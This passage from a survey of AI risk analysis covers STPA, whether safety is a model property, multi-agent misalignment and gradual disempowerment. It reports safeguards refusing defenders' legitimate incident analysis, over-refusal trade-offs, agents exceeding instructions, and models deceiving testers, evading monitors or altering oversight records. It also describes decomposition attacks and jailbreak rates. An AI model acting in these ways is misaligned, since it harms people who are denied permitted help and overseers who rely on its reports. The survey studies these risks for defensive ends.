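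Flehmig and colleagues illustrate the formula with ships that refuel with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking gas will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, which gives operators time to act before an automatic emergency shutdown. The designers could add equipment that monitors the AI and checks its input data. In the traditional formula, this normally counts as reducing risk. Flehmig and colleagues point out that it also complicates the operators' job, and that operators may not know what to do if the AI, the monitor and their own judgement disagree. Without better training and procedures, the extra equipment could increase the risk.

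That is a useful warning, but the formula cannot yet be used to calculate anything. Flehmig and colleagues assign no numbers in the hydrogen example, and they accept that the formula still needs empirical testing. They also do not specify how to combine the three components. The multiplication sign stands for an unspecified "interaction", since multiplying a list of accidents by a number has no obvious meaning.

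The range is also hard to justify. In the triage example, doubling the caseload multiplies the errors that reach patients by 3.5. If the normal workload has an STA of 1, the busy department would need an STA of 3.5, well above the maximum. The busy department would fit within the range only if the normal workload had an STA of about 0.57 or lower.

The hospital can also leave out the extra term and include the nurses' catch rate in the likelihood of harm, as the table above does. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the traditional formula can include such influences, but they worry that analysts will forget them. A separate term makes forgetting less likely, though an analyst who includes the nurses in both places would count the same problem twice.

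### Speed, judgement and models that behave differently under test

Critics object that hazard analysis is slow. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA takes much less time and money than older methods, but aircraft designers have longer schedules than AI companies, which may release several models in a year. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that their version needs time and expertise. One of their storyboard scenarios also shows how deadlines could undermine it, with a product due to launch before the analyst responsible for its safety had time to review the data.

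Much of an analysis remains valid when the model changes, because the managers, nurses and reporting lines stay the same. The hospital would mainly need to re-examine the parts that depend on the model, such as how often it errs and whether nurses can recognise the new kinds of error. It must do this before the new model goes into use. Carlucci and colleagues warn that an upgrade can immediately leave safeguards poorly matched to the new model, because the company tuned them to the previous one.

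AI can also speed up the work. Carlucci and colleagues had one language model propose loss scenarios and another sort them into groups, and they treated the results as candidates rather than a complete list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes hazards that an STPA found in this kind of tool. For example, the tool might send out a report that still contains known errors, or someone might alter the system description to steer the analysis. A hospital that uses such a tool will have to spend some of the time it saves checking the output.

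A second objection is that the results depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues agree that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards. In the triage example, an analyst who left out the managers would still discover that nurses miss errors, but would probably recommend more training for nurses, and so fall into the framing trap that the method is intended to avoid.

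Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and comparing their lists. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure for the last step, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. These measures make the analyst's choices easier to challenge, but they do not settle which hazards to spend money on first. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because public documents contain no data on how often anything goes wrong. A hospital or an AI company could rank hazards using its own records.

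The third objection is the most serious for advanced AI. A model might behave well when it detects a test and differently afterwards. An STPA diagram shows what the model can control, but not what it is inclined to do. The difficulty is greater for systems that learn their behaviour. In ordinary software, an analyst can read a controller's decision rule and check it for mistakes. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that analysts have to reinterpret the steps of the method when that rule is a trained neural network.

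STPA can address the possibility that a model deceives its testers. When analysts consider security, Leveson and Thomas tell them to ask how an adversary could falsify the feedback a controller receives. An analyst can treat the model as the possible adversary and its test results as the feedback. Because STPA considers the worst case, the analyst can require safeguards that do not depend on the model's honesty, such as limits on its access to other systems, without first estimating the probability of deception.

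Suppose the triage assistant errs in 5% of test cases but in 10% of real ones. A hospital that checked what happened to patients after the model rated them, as the analysis recommends, would have a good chance of discovering the higher rate, which the test alone would not show.

This works for an assistant that can only rate patients. An AI agent with access to a company's computers might find a route the analyst never drew, or alter the records people use to check on it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that their method of studying how safeguards wear down has this limit, because it assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions and that nothing is deliberately evading the controls. Researchers have to study a particular model itself to find out whether it would evade them.

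## Whether safety can be judged from the model alone

Studying a model may reveal whether it would evade its controls, but it can reveal much less about what people will do with its output. In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor generalized this point, arguing that, with a few exceptions, a safety question is meaningful only if it specifies who is using the model and where. At the time, companies were investing heavily in testing models before release, and policymakers were looking for an amount of training computation above which a model would count as dangerous. Both efforts assumed that a model is safe or unsafe in itself.

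### What the model cannot see

They argue that the harm in an output usually depends on how someone uses it. The model rarely has that information, and a person with a harmful purpose can leave that purpose out of the prompt. They conclude that most defences against misuse have to sit outside the model, where more of the context is visible.

Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a dangerous link or attachment. The email may say only that a project deadline is close and the details are attached. Honest people send such emails every day, and the danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to.

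Narayanan and Kapoor give other examples of harmful uses that rely on harmless-looking requests. A would-be bioterrorist would mostly need to ask about ordinary laboratory work, such as how to keep cells alive. A propagandist can ask a truthful model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards. This may work better than lying, since they cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

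None of these people needs a jailbreak, which developers might eventually train models to resist. The model responds properly to the request it receives. Attackers can also create such requests deliberately. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes "decomposition attacks", which split a harmful question into mundane ones. An attacker who wants a virus to escape the immune system might ask which features of viral proteins antibodies recognise, just as an immunology student would.

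### A million requests for persuasive emails

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests for persuasive emails and 1,000 come from fraudsters. If the fraudulent and legitimate requests look alike, a model that refuses every request stops all 1,000 fraudulent ones and blocks 999,000 legitimate ones. Refusing half the requests at random would stop about 500 fraudulent ones and block about 499,500 legitimate ones. Any policy based on the text alone blocks, on average, 999 legitimate requests for each fraudulent one it stops.

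Account monitoring can draw on more information. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account, take as long as necessary, and use a real attack as evidence of what the customer intended. Suppose the fraudsters have ten accounts and honest customers have 20,000. If a program flags nine of the ten fraudulent accounts and 1% of the honest ones, reviewers have a manageable 209 accounts to check, though some of the emails will already have gone out.

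Email filters at the receiving end can examine the link or attachment, and they work equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that such filters had become fairly good over a couple of decades. They admitted there was no reliable evidence on how well AI companies' monitoring worked, because the companies published so little about it.

Defences of this kind also shift the burden from developers to everyone else. Employers pay for the filters, and all of us have to learn that a realistic video proves nothing. Krueger worries about the same externality on a larger scale. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers should bear part of the burden but see no legal tool that would make them do so.

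### When it makes sense to refuse everyone

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and that models should refuse to produce it. They make another exception for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included non-consensual intimate images, until a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect consent, so it would have to refuse all intimate images. They changed the example but still considered this a worthwhile trade-off.

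That correction weakens the general argument. The model lacks the crucial context for both the emails and the images, yet a blanket refusal is reasonable only for the images. The difference must come from the costs. Refusing a whole class of requests is worthwhile if

p × h > (1 − p) × b

If one request in 1,000 is malicious, refusing them all is justified only if the harm prevented by refusing the malicious one is more than 999 times the benefit lost by refusing each legitimate one. A fraudster can write a decent email without help, so refusing to write it prevents little harm. Narayanan and Kapoor call the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do its "marginal risk". If a model gave someone the one missing step towards a pathogen that could kill thousands, refusal might be justified even if only one request in a million were malicious.

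Cullen O'Keefe, research director at the Institute for Law & AI, replied in May 2024 with "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property", a post in his newsletter, *Jural Networks*. He agreed with several of their points but rejected the general rule. His test is where in the development and use of AI an intervention works best, which is sometimes the model and sometimes the surrounding system or the place where people use it. He thought that finding the right place takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out any of these places do not help.

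O'Keefe's test is sensible, but applying it to any case requires estimating the costs and benefits. Under it, the two sides also disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor did not call alignment or red-teaming useless. They limited their main claim to misuse and thought it applied less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking. They agreed that studying the model makes sense when people rely on a flawed model for medical or legal advice.

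Developers can also change a model in ways that don't require it to judge anyone's intentions. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes between shaping a model's preferences and imposing hard limits on what it can do. To impose such limits, developers might filter dangerous material out of the training data, alter the trained model, or add controls on its inputs, outputs and actions. A model that has never learned to culture a dangerous virus doesn't have to distinguish malicious users from honest virologists. But the virologists lose its help too, and a model may piece together a dangerous method from harmless facts. The paper recommends using all three kinds of control because each has weaknesses.

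### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) makes a related distinction. Safety engineers have traditionally assessed "downstream" safety, which is the safety of a system in a particular use. "Upstream" safety is the safety of a general-purpose AI model before all its uses are known.

The risks of a humanoid robot depend on where it is used. In a care home, it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. A test of the robot alone would not show which precaution matters.

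Even a simple component is hard to assess without context. One of the three had advised on an electric car motor that manufacturers might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle only, or in other combinations. Considering every arrangement was more complicated than analysing one actual car, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

McDermid and colleagues also compared the failure rates discussed in the two fields. Engineers of safety-critical systems may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, while in tests of AI models, tens of per cent of jailbreak attempts succeed. They thought such jailbreak rates seemed very far from acceptable, but that what is acceptable depends on how the model is used. A model that is easy to jailbreak might be tolerable for recommending films but not for controlling a syringe pump.

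Upstream tests can still help downstream analysts decide what to look for. If researchers know that a model becomes unreliable when conditions change, the engineers of a self-driving car that uses it can ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to affect it. If a developer found that a medical model made more mistakes with hurried notes, a hospital could check whether its nurses write such notes on busy days. McDermid and colleagues call these general types of failure "deviation classes" and describe the idea as speculative.

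Some dangers extend beyond any one use, such as the theft of a model or the booking systems for every form of transport failing at once. A maritime regulator lacks the legal powers and staff to deal with them. McDermid and colleagues would make a national AI regulator responsible for such risks and have it advise industry regulators. Someone therefore still has to examine the general model, even when industry regulators understand the context in which it is used.

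### When safeguards blocked the defenders

In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first sent the attack commands and malicious code to commercial AI models. The requests were blocked by the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

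The team then used its own computers to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the logs stayed inside the company. The refusals seem to have done limited damage, but only because the team had another model and the hardware to run it.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of mistake, in which a safeguard refuses legitimate work because it lacks context. The account comes from Hugging Face, which distributes open models and so has an interest in showing their value, but the company said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

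The case also suggests that moving a safeguard outside the model is not enough. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* explains that Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model. The system around the model makes that decision, but if it relies on the same text, it still lacks the information the safeguards needed about who was asking.

Providers cannot rely only on what users say about themselves. CNA reports that in other recent breaches, attackers had fooled models into treating the work as defensive. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* argues that a provider needs information about the user that is hard for an adversary to manipulate. OpenAI had a programme for trusted users, but it did not announce Hugging Face's admission to it until after the attack. Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, argued in SecureWorld's *When AI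 Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) that no leading provider offered incident responders a verified way around the safeguards.

Attackers can download open models too. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the platform in July whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. The count does not show how capable these models are. But a person who runs one on their own computer faces neither refusals nor account monitoring, so the remaining defences have to be at the target. Hugging Face discovered the July attack through its own monitoring of unusual activity.

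### Dangers that come from the model's own conduct

Unlike the phishing case, the attack itself involved no fraudster hiding a purpose from the model. At least one of OpenAI's agents had recognised that the attack was out of scope. It had the information that a model writing a phishing email lacks, and the problem was what it did with that information.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not explain such cases, and they did not claim that it would. But someone who took their title as a general rule might neglect the research these cases need. A filter at the target may stop an agent but will not show whether the agent tends to exceed its instructions. Tests of that tendency should include the tools, difficult tasks and other agents the model will encounter in use. An ordinary chatbot conversation would reveal very little about how the model behaves as one of hundreds of agents.

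### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

Other dangers arise when a model's abilities develop faster than the defences against them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release GPT-6 Astra but limit its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

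By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws ("zero-days") in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Email filters are a mature defence against phishing, but there is no equivalent against a steady supply of zero-days. Somebody has to write a patch for each one, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, reported that Astra had found two new zero-days during testing and warned that the usual pace of patching may be too slow. Good software companies might eventually gain more from Astra than criminals do, but still suffer badly in the first few months. O'Keefe argued more generally in a second post that spreading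 a technology that favours defenders can still increase risk.

Refusals alone would be weak protection here. ThaiCERT put Astra's refusal rate for harmful requests at 91.5% after OpenAI improved it. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer may not be enough for an attack, but a determined attacker can try many more than ten times.

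OpenAI judged the danger by testing the model and then reduced it by controlling who could use it. It planned to start with the testers and then widen access for defensive work through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Staging access this way gives defenders a head start and uses the kind of information about users that the safeguards lacked in July. It does less to control the model's own conduct, since a copy of Astra used by a trusted tester could still exceed its instructions. Axios reports that OpenAI's additional safety work was meant to address that danger as well as misuse.

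Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended red teams to give early warning of such abilities, so the decision partly follows their advice. But they expected developers to avoid looking too hard, because a company that found a dangerous ability would have to admit to knowingly releasing it. OpenAI did look and announced what it found. It could withhold the dangerous functions, an option their argument left out, and it had a commercial reason to publicise them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for outside testers still stands, because a company that profits from a model's hacking skills has mixed motives when it assesses them.

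### Where each side is right

The answer depends on the kind of risk.

| Risk | What tests of the model can show | Where the main defence belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of ordinary skills, such as writing emails | That the model has the skill, which is rarely in doubt | Account monitoring and defences at the target |
| Content that is harmful in any context | Whether the model produces it | The model, with filters as a backup |
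| Bad advice in a particular job | How often the model is wrong on test cases | The model and the workplace together |
| Rare abilities that could do enormous damage | Whether the model has them | Limits on the model or on access to it until other defences are ready |
| A model that exceeds its instructions | How it behaves in realistic trials | Training and outside containment together |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the first row, which probably covers most cases of misuse. O'Keefe's reply matters most for rare and severe dangers, where a single failure could do more harm than a great many unnecessary refusals.

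A risk can also move from one row to another. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. That judgement was about the models of the time, and Astra's results show how quickly it could become outdated. The limits on Astra will lose much of their value once someone releases an open model with similar abilities. Until then, they give software companies time to find and patch flaws in their products, and the amount of protection depends on how many companies use that time.

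## Whether aligned systems add up to a safe society

Großmann argues that alignment is not sufficient for a safe society, because serious harm would remain even if every AI system did exactly what its user or developer intended. Part of that harm is misuse, since a system that does what a fraudster intends is aligned with the fraudster. He also makes the more surprising claim that people with ordinary aims can end up collectively worse off even when their AI systems serve each of them well.

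Nobody can test whether aligned systems add up to a safe society without a fixed standard of alignment. If people call a system misaligned whenever its use leads to something bad, alignment becomes sufficient for safety by definition. Großmann therefore wants the target set before anyone knows the outcome, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time. His example is an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If transformers later caused a disaster, the system would still have done what the people of 2000 reasonably wanted.

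### Harm without a misbehaving agent

Suppose the owners of two petrol stations in a remote town each tell an AI agent to set prices that make as much profit as possible. Each station earns $1,000 a day if both charge a low price and $1,500 if both charge a high price. A station that undercuts its rival earns $1,800 for one day, until the rival matches the cut. Undercutting therefore gains $300 once and loses $500 on every day that follows, so the two agents may settle on the high price without exchanging a message. Each agent would then be doing what its owner intended, but drivers would pay more for petrol.

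Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) report in *Institutional AI* that language-model agents in market experiments have divided up products or reduced competition without being told to. In their view, each agent successfully pursued its assigned goal, and the harm arose because those goals left out others' welfare.

A single system can also do harm by changing the data it later learns from. Großmann cites a 2018 study of predictive policing by Danielle Ensign and colleagues. Suppose police would find ten crimes a week in whichever of two districts they patrolled, and had already recorded 51 crimes in one and 49 in the other. Software that sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crime would choose the first district every week. After ten weeks the totals would be 151 and 49, which would seem to confirm the choice. Ensign and colleagues showed that such a runaway feedback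 loop can occur even when police record crime accurately wherever they go.

The policing case supports Großmann's argument less strongly than the petrol station case does. The police chief presumably wanted patrols where crime was highest, and recorded crime was only a proxy for that. Better software would compare crimes found per hour of patrol and sometimes check the other district. The petrol station case can't be corrected this way, because both agents already do what their owners want.

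### One failure in a million

A nearly perfectly aligned system still fails occasionally. If it fails once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, it fails 1,000 times a day. Whether that is alarming depends on what harm the failures do and what the system replaced. If people doing the same work made a serious mistake once in 10,000 cases, they would make 100,000 serious mistakes a day over the same billion cases.

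Großmann adds that one failure can cause others, for instance when an agent copies itself or passes on bad code. If each failure leads to r further failures on average, and r is below 1, the daily total is

1,000 / (1 − r)

Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 initial failures, and each failure causes r more on average. The total is 2,000 if r is 0.5 and 10,000 if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, failures keep spreading until something stops them. Reducing r from 0.9 to 0.5 prevents as many failures as making the model five times as reliable. Developers can partly reduce r by limiting what agents may copy, and organisations that use the agents can reduce it further by isolating affected systems quickly.

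### Teams of agents that behaved worse than one agent

The most detailed experiment on groups is in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Five of the eight authors work at Anthropic. The experiment compared the same model's results on 12 tasks when it worked alone and when it worked as a team of agents with different roles.

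Ten tasks were requests to a consultancy, each based on a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. One request was for ways a regional bank could increase its profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had allegedly done through discriminatory loans. In the team version, AI agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a business proposal. To keep the comparison fair, Shen and colleagues gave the single agent the same list of roles and asked it to simulate the team's discussion.

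In the other two tasks, agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and false articles attracted more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The ethical measures were the share of false articles recommended and the share of sepsis cases missed. For the consultancy, a language model graded each proposal from 1 to 7 against the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow.

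With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, partly because they refused the task more often and each refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations, which is very large. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which kind of system had written them. They also rated single agents higher, but by a smaller margin. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the language model gave them 0.85 and 0.42.

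The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers split the work into narrow pieces, and an agent that only had to search the web or project revenues rarely considered who might get hurt. Agents with a broader view did raise concerns, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and then stopped emailing the agents who raised them. On the news task, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second agent approved it, although it had built a more balanced program itself.

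The results changed when Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5.

| Single agent's lead on ethics (scale of 0 to 1) | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap between single agents and teams nearly closed in two settings. It did not change in the third, where both improved by the same amount. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large gap, as Opus 4.1 did. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics even when it worked alone. Shen and colleagues claim only that, in some realistic cases, good behaviour by one agent does not carry over to a team, and their evidence supports that.

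### Conformity in groups of 50

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied a much simpler interaction. They gave each of 50 copies of a model one of two opinions, such as "globalism" or "nationalism". They then repeatedly picked a copy at random, showed it what all the others supported, and asked it to choose. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions.

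In nearly every case, the probability that an agent chose the opinion its model preferred fitted one formula:

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, which is 1 if everyone holds the preferred opinion and −1 if everyone holds the other one. β is the strength of conformity, and h is the strength of the model's own preference. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours.

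With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent picks its preferred opinion 69% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 8% of the time when 90% of the group holds the other opinion. A large group that starts with most agents holding the other opinion can therefore stay that way, with about 94% of agents supporting it. If h were above about 0.27, the group would always end up with a majority for the preferred opinion.

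De Marzo and colleagues estimated that groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini and about 30% with ChatGPT. They also added agents whose opinions never changed. On one question about gender, 35 such agents moved a group of 50 to the opposite view, and the group kept that view after those agents were removed. On renewable energy, 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

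The experiment shows that testing one agent alone can fail to predict what a group will do, but it is much weaker evidence about harm. "Aligned" here means only that an agent follows its model's default leaning, and some of the pairs were as trivial as cats and dogs. The agents could not give reasons or remember earlier rounds, and the commercial models were small versions with reasoning turned off or minimized. Agents that could argue might correct a mistaken majority or persuade one another of something worse.

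Other work from 2026 suggests the same. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that the order in which agents speak can determine a group's decision, because early judgments spread whether or not they are correct. Großmann also describes an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues in which agents with a shared goal could talk privately. Some began to pursue conflicting goals, which reduced the group's performance, although agents that discussed colluding did not always do so.

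As Großmann acknowledges, none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Shen and colleagues' figures show that theirs were not. When asked how to increase sales of a painkiller, single agents that did not refuse scored 5.16 out of 7 on ethics.

### When comments and appeals cost almost nothing

Some institutions work only because using them takes effort. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that AI systems share their users' intentions and values, and argues that they could still overwhelm public bodies. Writing a comment on a proposed rule, appealing a decision or requesting records used to take an evening or more, which limited submissions to roughly the number officials could read.

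Public offices can be overloaded with requests even without AI. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. With AI, one person can cause the same kind of overload, often by accident.

Suppose 400 residents each send one comment on a plan for a new road, and the planning office can read 500. Every comment gets read. Now suppose each resident has an AI assistant that sends 25 different comments, all polite and accurate, to get the resident's concerns noticed. The office receives 10,000 comments and can read only 5% of them. A resident who sent only one would be less likely to be heard than the others, so nobody wants to stop first. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a congestion game, in which people overuse a shared resource (here, officials'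 attention) because each gains by using more.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) says AI-generated comments are already flooding American rulemaking, and suggests that agencies could check that each comment comes from a real person. That would remove comments from invented people, but the 400 residents are real, so the office would also need to limit each of them to one comment. Officials could use AI to sort the comments, but a biased system would keep some people's views from them. Mass commenting seems a serious but manageable risk, because agencies can change their procedures. The risk is greatest where the law requires agencies to process every submission and lawmakers are slow to amend it.

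AI advice could also make collective decisions worse by leading many people to make the same mistakes. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, a majority of independent voters is more reliable than any one of them if each is right more often than not. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If all 101 follow the same AI model and it is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. Real voters were never fully independent, since they watch the same news. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think AI could make the problem worse because people consult it throughout the day and in private, where nobody can publicly challenge a shared error.

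### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. Even brutal regimes eventually collapse if they neglect people's basic needs. AI could end this dependence on people and weaken their deliberate control.

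US workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff will lose business to those that don't. People will also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers another reason to automate. As wages shrink, people will have less influence on the economy through what they buy.

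People could lose influence over the economy even while becoming richer. If the economy grew tenfold and consumers' share of spending fell from 70% to 14%, they would spend twice as much as before but have a fifth of their former influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

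A state that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative. If it relied on taxes from AI profits instead, it would have much less reason to give them a say. AI could also replace people as artists and even as companions. Governments with such systems would gain unusual influence over what their citizens believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise.

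Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and winning over the public. Weaker rules then let them automate more, which increases their profits. Kulveit and colleagues use this loop to answer the objection that people would notice and stop it. People would normally use the state to protect their place in the economy, but they would be losing influence over the state at the same time.

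This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. An employer who replaces a clerk with an AI agent gets what the employer wanted, as does a minister who uses one to draft a speech. If the argument is right, it describes the most far-reaching harm that would remain after alignment. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

It is also the hardest answer to test. The argument explains how each loop could work, but not how strong the loop is or how much automation would trigger it. The link between taxes and democracy is also looser than the argument suggests. Norway has remained a democracy while drawing much of its public revenue from oil and gas for decades, though it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still depends on human officials and soldiers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such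 accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. Mass unemployment might instead cause unrest or a financial crisis that cuts off funding for new AI systems well before people have lost control.

### Whether aligned advisers could prevent it

A defender of alignment can reply that people in this future would have excellent advisers. An honest and very capable AI could tell voters that they were losing influence, long before it became obvious, and suggest what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people may fail to coordinate, but this answer is partly based on the limits of people without such help.

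The reply works well for the planning office, where the 400 assistants could see that sending 25 comments leaves everyone worse off and agree to submit one joint document listing the points on which residents disagree. It works badly for the petrol stations, because the owners' advisers would truthfully report that high prices are profitable. A company's adviser might warn that mass automation will harm society, but add that the company will go bankrupt if it alone keeps its staff.

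A warning does not change what each company gains by automating, so a government would still have to enforce any agreement the advisers helped people reach. Advisers would help most if they served citizens as well as companies and gave the warning while voters still had enough power to act on it. Gradual change helps here because it leaves more time than a sudden takeover would.

### Imperfect alignment or insufficient alignment

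Another reply is that the agents in these experiments were poorly aligned, and that better-aligned agents would form better groups. Shen and colleagues' transcripts support this more than their general conclusion suggests. The agent that maximised misinformation broke the principles it was trained on, and so did the agent that approved the strategy. In each unethical consultancy, an agent also had to write the final proposal. The same model behaved better alone than in a team, so its training had not prepared it for working in one. Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1 in two of the three settings, which fits this reading.

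The reply doesn't work for the petrol stations or the planning office. One could insist that a truly aligned agent would refuse to raise prices at the drivers' expense, but its owner never asked it to refuse. Alignment would then have to include the interests of everyone affected, which is a much more demanding standard than doing what the user or developer intends.

Developers can also train and test whole groups of agents. Shen and colleagues found that simply adding reviewers did not close the gap, but they suggest that monitoring agents or team-wide rules might. Großmann objects that this only moves the problem up a level, because an aligned group will then interact with other groups, people and institutions. That is true, but engineers face the same difficulty when they test an engine, then the aircraft, and then its behaviour in traffic, and testing at each level prevents some accidents.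 The objection is strongest at the level of a whole society, because nobody can test one before deploying AI in it.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Shen and colleagues' comparison of two models, each working alone and in a team, is a good basis for a more decisive experiment. Researchers would first write down the principles that each agent has to follow. They would then test each agent alone, giving it the role and messages it would receive in a team, and put only the agents that passed into teams. Raters who did not know the outcome would check every action in the teams for a breach of the principles.

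The researchers would need to allow for rare failures. About 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 decisions. But if a team makes 1,600 decisions and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, about 80% of team projects will contain at least one failure even if the agents don't influence one another. Only a share above that would be evidence that interaction makes agents worse.

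| Explanation | What the experiment would find |
|---|---|
| The individual agents were imperfectly aligned | The gap between teams and single agents disappears as the agents improve, and every harmful result involves a breach by some agent |
| Individual alignment is not sufficient | Some teams produce harmful results although no agent breached its principles |
| Developers can align groups directly | Teams trained on some tasks also behave better on new tasks and in new team structures |

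The last two findings could both be true. If they were, developers would need to train groups because good individual agents were not enough.

The argument about gradual disempowerment concerns whole economies over many years, so no laboratory experiment can settle it. Researchers could look for early signs by tracking the share of income that goes to workers and comparing countries as AI spreads through them. If governments that came to rely on taxes from AI companies also became less responsive to their voters, that would be the first direct support for Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

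## Who decides what an AI system is aligned with

An AI agent that sets prices at a petrol station can serve the owner by raising them or drivers by keeping them low. It can't do both, so somebody has to decide whose interests count. At present, the companies that train AI models make most of these decisions, sometimes under pressure from governments.

### Six possible targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, who works on the ethics of AI at Google DeepMind, distinguished six things that a developer might try to align a system with. If a woman with a gambling problem tells her AI assistant to move her savings into her betting account, what the assistant does depends on which of these it is aligned with.

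| Target | What the assistant follows | What it might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Her literal words | Move everything, including next week's rent |
| Intentions | What she meant | Move the money but keep back the rent |
| Revealed preferences | What her past behaviour shows she prefers | Top up the account every Friday before she asks |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and well informed | Move less, because she has overestimated her chances of winning |
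| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Refuse, and suggest paying off her credit card |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | Consider her children too, who depend on the same savings |

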